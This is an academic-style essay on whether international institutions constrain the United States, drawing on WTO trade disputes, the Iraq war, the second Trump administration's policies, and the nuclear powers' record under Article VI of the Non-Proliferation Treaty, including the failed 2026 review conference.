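Trade offers the best evidence that a rule has constrained the United States. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Under the WTO, from 1995, rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. The loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges. If the loser still refused to comply, the winner could ask for permission to retaliate with tariffs. The United States complied with most of the rulings against it, though often slowly.

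In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel, meant to last three years. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, some from states that mattered in the coming election, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December. His administration had plainly wanted to break the rule, and it stopped after doing so. But American manufacturers that used steel had also been complaining about the price, and Bush said that the tariffs had done their job.

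Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state, also won a case, over American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 WTO arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept its restrictions. The same rules applied in both cases: the WTO left punishment to the winning state and authorized it to retaliate. That permission was valuable to a partner as large as the European Union but of little use to a small state like Antigua, which could not do enough damage to change American policy.

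Even this much restraint depended on American cooperation. Appointing an appeal judge required the consent of every WTO member. American officials had complained for years that the judges were inventing obligations that nobody had agreed to, and the Obama administration blocked one reappointment in 2016. The first Trump administration then blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals. The Biden administration continued the policy. Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. The United States had used the consent rule to disable the appeals system, and no state had the right to retaliate against it for doing so.

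This supports Schweller's view in the long run, although binding seems to have worked for about twenty years. When the Appellate Body was disabled, American exporters also lost a reliable way to enforce their rights, but three administrations, drawn from both parties, thought this loss was acceptable.

### Iraq in 2003

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. In November 2002 the Council unanimously warned Iraq of "serious consequences" if it did not disarm. The United States, Britain and Spain later sought a second resolution to support an invasion, found that they lacked the votes, and withdrew it. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003. It argued that Council resolutions from 1990 and 1991 already authorised the invasion, but most international lawyers disagreed.

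Invading Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval had real disadvantages for the United States. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory. Other countries paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised, but the United States paid for most of the much more expensive 2003 war itself. However, much of that expense came from a long insurgency, which the Council's approval might not have prevented. Just over two months after the invasion began, the Council recognised the American and British occupation and lifted its sanctions on Iraq.

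The Bush administration spent months seeking approval, which suggests that it valued legitimacy, but it was not willing to give up the war to get it. The case therefore supports Glaser's view that the prospect of losing legitimacy fails to restrain a state when it believes the stakes are high.

In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) kept his theory after the war but acknowledged that America's unrivalled power and new security threats, which its allies did not all share, had made the old order more fragile. He thought Washington might be tempted to deal with other countries one at a time, as a patron with clients. But he expected this approach to prove too expensive and thought it overestimated American power. He also expected the United States to want strong institutions in place before China and India caught up. His confidence again depended on American leaders expecting their country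 to decline and investing in rules in response.

### The second Trump administration

Ikenberry's theory implies that a leader who expects their country to weaken will value institutions more. Donald Trump's view when he returned to office in January 2025 fits poorly with this. According to the Munich Security Conference, he thought the international order was a bad deal that contributed to America's decline by letting rivals and partners gain disproportionately. Whether a leader who expects decline values institutions more seems to depend on whom the leader thinks they benefit.

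The Trump administration left many institutions altogether. In January 2025 it gave notice that it would quit the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement, and it was out of both a year later. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from a further 66 international bodies and agreements. Members are generally allowed to leave, so these decisions broke few rules, though the United States left its last World Health Organization dues unpaid. The immediate harm fell largely on other countries, which gives only weak support to Ikenberry's idea that leaving an institution hurts the state that leaves.

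The tariffs Trump announced in April 2025 were a clearer breach. They set duties of at least 10 per cent on most imports, with higher rates for dozens of countries. WTO members promise to keep their tariffs below agreed limits and not to discriminate among one another, and these tariffs broke both promises. Japan had resisted American trade demands in the 1990s with the WTO's help, but in July 2025 it accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports, and the European Union accepted the same rate a few days later. China did better. Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, attributes Trump's sharp change of course in their trade war to China's dominance in processing rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need.

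The most effective legal limit on Trump's tariffs came from inside the United States. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of them did not authorise tariffs. Trump used other laws to impose new ones, but he obeyed the ruling, whereas the WTO's rules had not secured even that much compliance.

The administration also used force several times without the Security Council's approval. It bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas in January 2026. Soon afterwards it joined Israel in a larger attack on Iran, which grew into a region-wide war, according to Kupchan's *Between Two Orders*. The Venezuelan raid brought protests but no serious penalty. The war on Iran was costly, mainly because Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. NATO allies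 resisted American demands for help policing the Gulf. Drezner judges that the terms the United States reached with Iran in June 2026 fell well short of the 2015 nuclear agreement, which Trump had abandoned in his first term.

Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland is harder to interpret. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed it, including Denmark, the NATO ally to which the island belongs. This was the kind of domination that binding is supposed to rule out. He dropped the threat within days. By then Europeans had discussed retaliation, financial markets had fallen and some members of Congress had objected. NATO has no procedure for punishing a member that threatens another. It may still have mattered by giving Americans a reason to object, but nobody can show that from the outcome alone.

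### Ikenberry's later answers

Ikenberry's forecasts have become gloomier, though he still thinks institutions are durable. *Liberal World* (2018), an essay he wrote with Deudney, acknowledged that the United States and Britain had chosen to undermine their own system but argued that it was too soon to declare the liberal order dead. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), he tested the book's argument against the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he called the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order. In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, a February 2026 interview with the student journalist Maben (2026), he said a collapse had become more likely because the second Trump administration was deliberately trying to dismantle the order.

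He still thought the institutions themselves were very hard to destroy. A president cannot formally take the United States out of NATO without Congress, but can make the alliance less useful. The World Health Organization and the trade bodies would continue with less money or more Chinese influence, and countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia would try to keep them working until a later American government returned.

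But institutions can survive without restraining the state that made them, and Ikenberry conceded a good deal about restraint. Other countries now know that a president like Trump can be elected twice, so they will worry about another one whatever his successor promises. Ikenberry proposes that Congress take back control over tariffs and security, so that a president can no longer govern by executive order. Restraint would then depend mainly on American law and the people who can enforce it.

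The institutions' survival also counts against part of Schweller's argument, that an institution binds weaker states when a strong state backs it. The United States has stopped backing the WTO's appeal system, but the European Union, China and other members have set up a substitute and agreed to use it among themselves. China remains committed to the trading system because it needs export markets, as Ikenberry points out. The rules have constrained these members more than the United States, which founded the system. These members seem to keep the rules because the rules help them deal with one another, much as Keohane argued.

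### What has abandoning restraint cost?

Ikenberry's theory also implies that abandoning restraint will harm a leading state. Drezner makes the most detailed case that this is happening to the United States. Much American power comes from networks that other countries use, such as the dollar-based financial system. Those countries joined because the networks were useful and because they expected the United States to use them as weapons only in exceptional cases, if at all. American self-binding supported that belief, and Drezner thinks it has "mostly dissolved".

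He finds that the United States now coerces other countries more often and makes larger demands, but that its success rate has hardly changed. Close allies have made trade concessions, but they are also looking for ways to depend less on the United States, and countries that fear exploitation will be slower to join any new American network. Besch and Varma (2026), in *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?*, similarly report that American power is deeply entrenched in Europe, but that governments there are reducing their exposure to American politics where they can.

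Others expect military and diplomatic losses. Dumbacher argues in *Fighting Without Friends* that strained alliances will make American military operations harder and that Washington has already lost influence over the global security agenda. Stephen Walt, a realist at Harvard, calls the new policy "predatory hegemony" because the United States uses its position to extract concessions and tribute from both friends and enemies. He predicts early gains but eventually a country that is "poorer, less secure, and less influential" (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Kupchan is more sympathetic to Trump's aim because he thinks the old order had to come down, but he complains that Trump is building little to replace it and that the tariffs have failed to bring back manufacturing jobs.

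These are mostly forecasts by critics of the policy, and the measurable losses are still modest. Drezner acknowledges that the move away from the dollar has been slow and marginal. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, has more than 11,500 member institutions, while China's alternative has 194 direct participants. If larger losses do come, many will arrive after the officials responsible have left, and losses that fall on a later government do little to restrain the present one. Preble, in *Some Thoughts about Power*, says that the administration does not care whether its strategy stops working after 2029.

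The American public may be a more immediate limit. Wertheim (2026), in *The End of Primacy Without Pain*, argues that Americans have long accepted their country's global role on the understanding that they would have to sacrifice little for it. Over the past decade, American foreign policy has turned towards rivalry with other major powers, but defence spending has grown more slowly than the economy. According to The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology*, only 41 per cent of Americans supported the war on Iran when it began, which is low for the start of an American war. But public reluctance limits expensive commitments to defend allies as much as it limits wars of choice. It did not prevent the war on Iran, and it offers little protection against tariffs or a short raid.

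### Was the United States bound, or did it not want to defect?

George Downs and two colleagues pointed out in 1996 that high rates of compliance prove little if governments mostly sign agreements that require what they would have done anyway. Showing that an institution bound the United States requires evidence that its leaders wanted to break a rule, could have broken it, and gave way because of the institution. Records of their private discussions would help, since public explanations are unreliable. Bush, for example, had reason to say that his steel tariffs had succeeded whether or not the WTO had forced him to end them.

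Comparing similar decisions made with and without a working institution also helps. In 2018 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on steel from most countries. A WTO panel ruled against it in December 2022, as the Appellate Body had ruled against Bush's tariffs, but by then the Appellate Body had no judges left. The Biden administration rejected the ruling, appealed to the Appellate Body anyway and kept the tariff. The contrast with 2003 suggests the working system had made a difference. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States now said its national security was at stake, and because the same change in American attitudes may explain both the tariffs and the lack of judges.

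The change of government in 2025 allows another comparison, because the president's wishes were very different in February 2025 from what they had been in December 2024, while treaties and institutions were largely the same. American conduct should have changed slowly if institutions had constrained the United States, but immediately if it had been following the rules by choice. In trade, health and climate policy, its conduct changed within months, which is strong evidence that much of the earlier restraint had been a matter of preference. This is also a problem for Jervis, because habits and attitudes belong to particular officials, and an election can replace the ones at the top.

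The same comparison counts against Schweller's explanation. If trust in American intentions had kept the alliances together, they should have begun to break up when that trust went. The trust has certainly been shaken. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Middle Powers Take Center Stage* reports that at Davos in January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a "rupture in the world order", and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, described a shift to a world without rules. *So How Is The Concert of Trump Going?* (Drezner, 2026) describes Washington accommodating China at the expense of its Pacific allies. Yet no NATO member has left the alliance to balance against the United States. Dependence probably explains more of this than trust does. The allies can't quickly replace American weapons, intelligence and troops, so the institutions may have bound them more tightly than they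 bound the United States.

Schweller's proposed test has produced mixed results so far. The United States has broken more rules as its relative economic weight has fallen, as he would expect, but many other states still follow them, as Jervis would expect. A few years is too short a period to test a claim about slow change, and scholars disagree about how far the United States has declined.

A sharper test would be a president who wanted to leave NATO while Congress refused to agree. If the president stayed in and kept American forces committed to Europe's defence, binding would have worked on a matter of the highest importance. If the president obeyed the law but brought the troops home, the treaty would have survived but would have constrained the United States very little.

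## What did the nuclear powers promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what have they done?

Alliances and trade rules seldom limit the weapons that make a state dominant. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, contains a promise by the nuclear powers about nuclear weapons. This promise differs from a single hegemon's commitments because a group of rivals made it. But the group's position over the treaty's other members is much like a hegemon's, because it helps to enforce a ban on weapons that it keeps.

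### Five states and everyone else

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five of its 191 members meet that definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons but never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

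Non-nuclear members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. The five nuclear powers promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states build them, but they don't have to accept inspections. All members keep the right to civil nuclear energy.

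The treaty imposes an asymmetric obligation, a rule under which the strong and the weak owe different things, or owe them on different terms of timing, inspection and penalty. A non-nuclear state must keep its side of the bargain from the day it joins. If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA can report it to the Security Council, where the five nuclear powers hold vetoes. Their own duty to disarm has no deadline and no inspectors. Twelve non-nuclear states, including Japan, Germany and Mexico, recommended fuller reporting by the nuclear states because the treaty has no specific mechanism for holding them to account (Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties*, 2026).

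### The wording of Article VI

The promise to disarm is in Article VI, a single sentence in which each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" for ending the nuclear arms race and for nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament.

Ending the arms race is the only one of these goals with any timing attached, and the wording, "at an early date", is loose. States could end the race without giving up any warheads, if they stopped adding to their arsenals and improving them. Nuclear disarmament would require them to get rid of the weapons.

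General and complete disarmament would abolish national armed forces, apart from those needed to keep order at home and supply United Nations peacekeepers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for it in 1961 and each proposed a draft treaty in 1962, though the idea sounds unrealistic now. This part of the article applies to non-nuclear states too, since they also have armies. Nuclear states have sometimes argued that they can't be expected to give up their nuclear weapons until general disarmament happens. Their critics reply that the article lists nuclear disarmament separately and does not make it conditional on anything else.

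### What the non-nuclear states asked for

Most of the bargaining took place in an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. Britain took part, France left its seat empty, and China was not a member. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had asked for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The committee's eight non-aligned members wanted the treaty to come with, or lead to, tangible steps to halt the arms race and reduce stockpiles. Sweden proposed linking it to a ban on nuclear tests and an end to producing material for bombs, and India wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons as well.

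In August 1967 the two chairs presented identical drafts that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico responded by proposing an article that would have obliged the nuclear states to negotiate on a list of measures, including a ban on all tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the elimination of existing stockpiles. The chairs accepted a duty to negotiate in good faith, but they dropped the list and applied the duty to all parties instead of only the nuclear states. Sweden later got them to add "at an early date" and to specify nuclear disarmament.

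Mexico had not asked for a duty to reach agreement, because it recognised that the nuclear powers would never sign a treaty containing one. Non-nuclear states also wanted a binding promise that nobody would attack them with nuclear weapons. Instead, they got a Security Council resolution welcoming the intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to seek help for any non-nuclear member of the treaty that suffered a nuclear attack.

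The non-nuclear states won two concessions on procedure. Members would meet every five years to review how the treaty was working, and it would last only 25 years unless they agreed to extend it. The superpowers had wanted it to be permanent from the start. The time limit was probably worth more than any of the wording on disarmament, because the non-nuclear states could withhold their agreement to an extension. India thought the bargain unfair and refused to sign.

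### Making the treaty permanent

The treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995. A majority of members could extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods, and the nuclear states wanted an indefinite extension. They had enough votes, but a permanent treaty that a large minority had opposed would have lacked authority. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, therefore assembled a package that members could accept without voting.

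In return for making the treaty permanent, the non-nuclear states received a stronger review process and a set of principles on disarmament. The principles called for a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, early negotiations to stop producing material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear states to reduce their arsenals. Arab states also received a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official who was then in Canada's delegation, says this resolution was essential to winning their support. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) reports that none of the resolution's requirements has been met 31 years later. Israel remains outside the treaty.

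When the non-nuclear states agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, they gave up a deadline that any fixed extension would have renewed, in return for promises about future conduct. Governments completed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Negotiations on bomb material have hardly begun.

### The World Court's reading

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. In July 1996 the court held that it would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be lawful for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. They also held unanimously, though the Assembly had not asked about this, that states must pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations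 on nuclear disarmament.

Those last words go beyond the text of Article VI. Lawyers distinguish a duty to try from a duty to succeed, and the Court said that the article imposes more than a duty to try. But no state can conclude a negotiation alone, so a state can hardly be in breach every time talks fail. It makes more sense to read the opinion as requiring states to negotiate with the aim of reaching an agreement. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the Court had said that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not when a party insists on its own position without considering any change to it.

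Christopher Ford, then a senior American arms-control official, rejected the Court's reading in a 2007 paper. He argued that the negotiators in Geneva had considered specific disarmament duties and left them out, so Article VI requires only a good-faith effort. The drafting history supports him on that point, but it also shows that the promise was more than a courtesy, because non-nuclear states insisted on it.

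Advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice are not binding. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sought a binding judgment by filing cases at the Court against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not agree to appear.

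In October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether anyone had broken the law. It held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the islands' earlier statements had not made the three governments aware that they were being accused of a breach. The judges divided eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. Four months later, Britain changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agreed to be judged. A separate suit in the American courts failed in 2017, when judges ruled that they could not enforce Article VI.

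### The promises of 2000 and 2010

At the 2000 review conference, the five went further than before and gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their nuclear arsenals completely. This was one of thirteen practical steps, which also included bringing the test ban into force and preserving the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. General and complete disarmament appeared as a separate step, which weakened the argument that nuclear disarmament had to wait for it.

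In 2002 the United States withdrew from the missile-defence treaty, and Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty on long-range weapons that the thirteen steps had also endorsed. At the 2005 conference, the Bush administration did not want to reaffirm what its predecessor had agreed, and the meeting failed. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *Failure not an option* (2026), disagreements over Article VI had also contributed to the failures of the 1980 and 1990 conferences.

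The mood improved under President Obama, and in 2010 the members adopted a plan of 64 actions. In Action 5, the nuclear states committed to faster progress on the steps agreed in 2000, including cuts to all types of nuclear weapon and a smaller role for them in military policy. They were to report in 2014. The undertaking of 2000 is in a conference document, not a treaty, so legally it shows at most how the members understood Article VI, though Rauf calls it a legal commitment.

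No review conference since 2010 has agreed on a substantive final document. In 2015 the United States, supported by Britain and Canada, blocked one over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked another over passages about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had occupied.

### The 2026 review conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft on 6 May. Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Clock Ticks Down* that delegates in 2022 had waited until the final week for one.

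The first draft was fairly demanding. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired in February. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), Viet proposed that the conference say it "deeply regrets" the expiry and call on both countries to start negotiating a successor. He also proposed that it reaffirm everything the members had agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010.

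In a second draft on 13 May, he added calls for urgent action and a reference to "the lack of progress on good faith negotiations". According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, France and Russia objected that such additions separated disarmament from the "strategic context". China disliked a passage about bringing more states into arms-control agreements. The United States and Russia opposed a call for states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

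A third draft followed on 17 May. Delegates spent two full sessions the next day commenting on the preamble alone and did not finish it, so Viet moved the talks behind closed doors. On 21 May he produced a much shorter text, and around midnight he issued the final eight-page version.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| American and Russian arsenals | Negotiate a successor to New START | No mention of New START |
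| Talks among the five | Urgent action on disarmament | "Constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" |
| Promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | Reaffirmed | Recalled |
| Humanitarian harm | From "any use" of nuclear weapons | From "nuclear war" |
| Nuclear states' reports on their progress | Open, interactive discussion in every review cycle | A private session, in the next cycle only |

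Viet also removed a statement that making the treaty permanent did not entitle the five nuclear powers to keep their weapons permanently, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Russia had wanted "ultimate and complete elimination" instead of "total elimination". Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, conclude that the changes let the nuclear states set their own pace of disarmament.

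Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and attended the conference, writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) that the five nuclear powers methodically forced out any passage committing them to begin "negotiations on disarmament", or even to hold urgent discussions. Article VI already commits them to such negotiations, so they were refusing to repeat a promise they had made in 1968. Kimball's organisation campaigns for arms control, and the last round of bargaining was secret, so outsiders can't be sure who demanded each deletion. But the drafts show what was removed, and several of the five had objected to similar passages in open session. The final text still referred to Article VI in general terms.

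At the 2026 review conference, the United States tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty, but most other members insisted on keeping it. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the final draft still called on the nuclear states to ratify the test-ban treaty.

The conference finally broke down over Iran. The United States insisted on the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to be singled out and objected that Viet had removed a reference to the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. Viet could have put the text to the conference and made one of them block it in public. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how Viet spared them both by announcing that there was no consensus and that he would not submit the document for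 adoption.

Viet called a third successive failure "disastrous for this regime". By June he was milder, telling a meeting in Washington that the outcome was "disappointing, but it was not surprising", according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). The next review conference will be in 2031.

The conference's collapse is poor evidence about Article VI, because a dispute about Iran caused it. The United States said it had been ready to accept the final draft. If it had settled that dispute with Iran, the conference might well have adopted a text that required less of the nuclear states than the treaty does.

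### How many warheads remain?

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. By the start of 2026 it had fallen by 83 per cent, to about 12,187. About 9,745 of these are available for military use, and the rest are retired, largely intact and awaiting dismantlement. These figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated. They are estimates, because most governments keep the true numbers secret.

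| Country | Usable | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 0 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| Britain | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that there are about 130 more usable warheads than a year earlier. Part of that increase reflects a new estimate of Russia's arsenal, so not all 130 are new weapons. China is building more, however, and had about 20 more warheads than a year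 earlier. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260.

It is hard to say how much of the long decline came from treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles, and they had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. These treaties restricted missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them, but none required either side to dismantle the warheads it removed.

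Much of the scrapping followed decisions each government made on its own. In autumn 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced plans to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The American stockpile fell from about 22,200 warheads in 1989 to about 11,500 in 1993, the year before START I entered into force. The treaties probably helped by assuring each side that the other was cutting too, but the end of the Cold War had removed most of the reasons for keeping so many weapons. Kristensen and colleagues find that the vast majority of the global reduction happened in the 1990s.

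### New START and nuclear testing in 2026

New START gave the United States and Russia the right to inspect each other's bases and receive data on each other's forces. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended. The United States never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

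No replacement has followed. The Trump administration wants a wider agreement that includes China. In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said that their statement set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The year 2026 was therefore the first since 1972 in which no agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, and this was still the case at the beginning of December.

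The record on testing is better. None of the five has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since 1996, although the test-ban treaty is not in force. It still needs ratification by nine states, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume (Peach 2026), but his energy secretary soon said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In May 2026 all five still had a moratorium on explosive tests. The United States accuses China of secretly carrying out a small explosive test in 2020, which China denies.

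### Have the nuclear states complied?

The five nuclear powers can make a reasonable case that they have kept their promise. Article VI requires them to pursue negotiations, and the two largest powers did so for long periods. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, the year before the treaty was signed, and is now about 88 per cent smaller. France has closed its test site and the plants that made material for its bombs, and has scrapped its land-based missiles. Britain has kept only its submarine-launched nuclear weapons.

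They also argue that disarmament has to proceed step by step, without making anyone less secure, because a state that disarms while its rivals rearm makes war more likely. NATO governments add that American nuclear protection gives countries such as Germany less reason to build their own bombs. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, has argued that stability requires other countries to show restraint too, according to an annotated bibliography from CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory.

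The five disagree about who should act next, and the United States, China and Russia have each made an offer that another has turned down. The United States says that China, whose arsenal is growing, has the same duty as everyone else, and has proposed talks among all five. China says that the countries with the largest arsenals must go first and that it has "no interest" in the American proposal. Russia wants to discuss New START's limits with the United States.

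The treaty called for an early end to the arms race, but critics of the nuclear powers point out that the world's arsenal grew from roughly 38,000 warheads when it took effect in 1970 to 70,300 in 1986. The deepest cuts were made three decades ago, and all five powers are modernising their remaining weapons. Kimball argues that none of them can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. Kristensen and colleagues make the milder charge that plans to keep large arsenals indefinitely conflict with the treaty's "objective and spirit".

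Many non-nuclear states also reject the argument that a poor security environment justifies postponing disarmament, according to a United Nations summary of a 2024 preparatory meeting. They did not make their own promise not to acquire nuclear weapons conditional on feeling safe, though any member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The nuclear states also help create the dangers they cite as reasons for waiting.

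The five did not promise to be rid of nuclear weapons by now, and critics go too far if they mean that they did. The non-nuclear states asked for specific measures in 1967 and did not get them. The five made a narrower promise to negotiate in good faith. The United States and the Soviet Union had a strong defence on that promise in 1991, when they had just destroyed a class of missiles and signed START I. It would be much harder to defend any of the five today. A state that proposes talks on terms the others are known to reject falls short of the standard the Court set in 1969, unless it is willing to change those terms.

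Even when arms control was going well, the nuclear powers carried out only part of Article VI. The American and Russian treaties limited the arms race and reduced the largest arsenals, but they left each side with enough weapons to destroy the other. The five nuclear powers have never negotiated with one another on eliminating nuclear weapons, and they did not take part when other states negotiated a treaty banning such weapons in 2017. Nobody has seriously negotiated general and complete disarmament since the 1960s, and the non-nuclear states, which also promised to pursue it, have rarely complained about the lack of progress.

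## Why did the disarmament pledge not bind, and what does that show?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has restrained the states without nuclear weapons far better than those with them. Forecasters in the 1960s thought that 20 to 25 states could soon have the bomb. Scheinman (2021) notes that the number of nuclear-armed states has hardly changed in thirty years, because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea built its own. The treaty has restrained the two groups differently partly because of how the drafters worded each side's promise.

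### The two sides' duties

The table compares what Articles II and III require of non-nuclear members with what Article VI requires of the five nuclear-weapon states. The terms come from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA).

| Feature | Non-nuclear members | The five nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Never make, receive or otherwise acquire a nuclear explosive | Pursue negotiations in good faith |
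| Deadline | From the day of joining | "At an early date" for ending the arms race, none for disarmament |
| Inspection | IAEA checks on all nuclear material in peaceful use | None required |
| Who judges a breach | The IAEA's board, then the Security Council | Nobody |
| Penalty | Sanctions, or even force, if the Council agrees | None, and each can veto Council action |
| Power to block amendments | Only while sitting on the IAEA's board | Each of the five, permanently |

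An inspector who finds undeclared plutonium in a non-nuclear state has strong evidence of a breach, but good faith is harder to measure. According to Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics*, Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced the wording behind Article VI in September 1967, called it an "imperfect obligation", a legal term for a duty that nobody can enforce. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that leaders in both Washington and New Delhi found it fairly easy to accept "vague and lofty calls" for disarmament because they expected those calls to have little practical effect.

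The disarmament pledge has no deadline, so the five nuclear-weapon states can't miss one. They can answer complaints with new promises, as they did in 2000 and 2010. They let the IAEA visit some of their civil plants, but no international inspectors count their warheads.

The five do have one precise duty, which is not to give anyone else nuclear weapons or control over them. A long dispute about this duty shows why a treaty needs a judge as well as clear wording. The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and trains allied pilots to drop them. Iran and many non-aligned states call this a breach. NATO governments answer that the United States would keep control of the bombs until the moment of use. Rauf reports that delegates at the 2026 review conference argued over the practice and that the conference's final draft left it out.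 The treaty names no court or committee that could settle the question.

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions, which it lifted after the 2015 nuclear agreement. The sanctions came back into force on 28 September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. No nuclear power has faced anything similar over Article VI, and any of the five permanent members could veto sanctions against itself or an ally.

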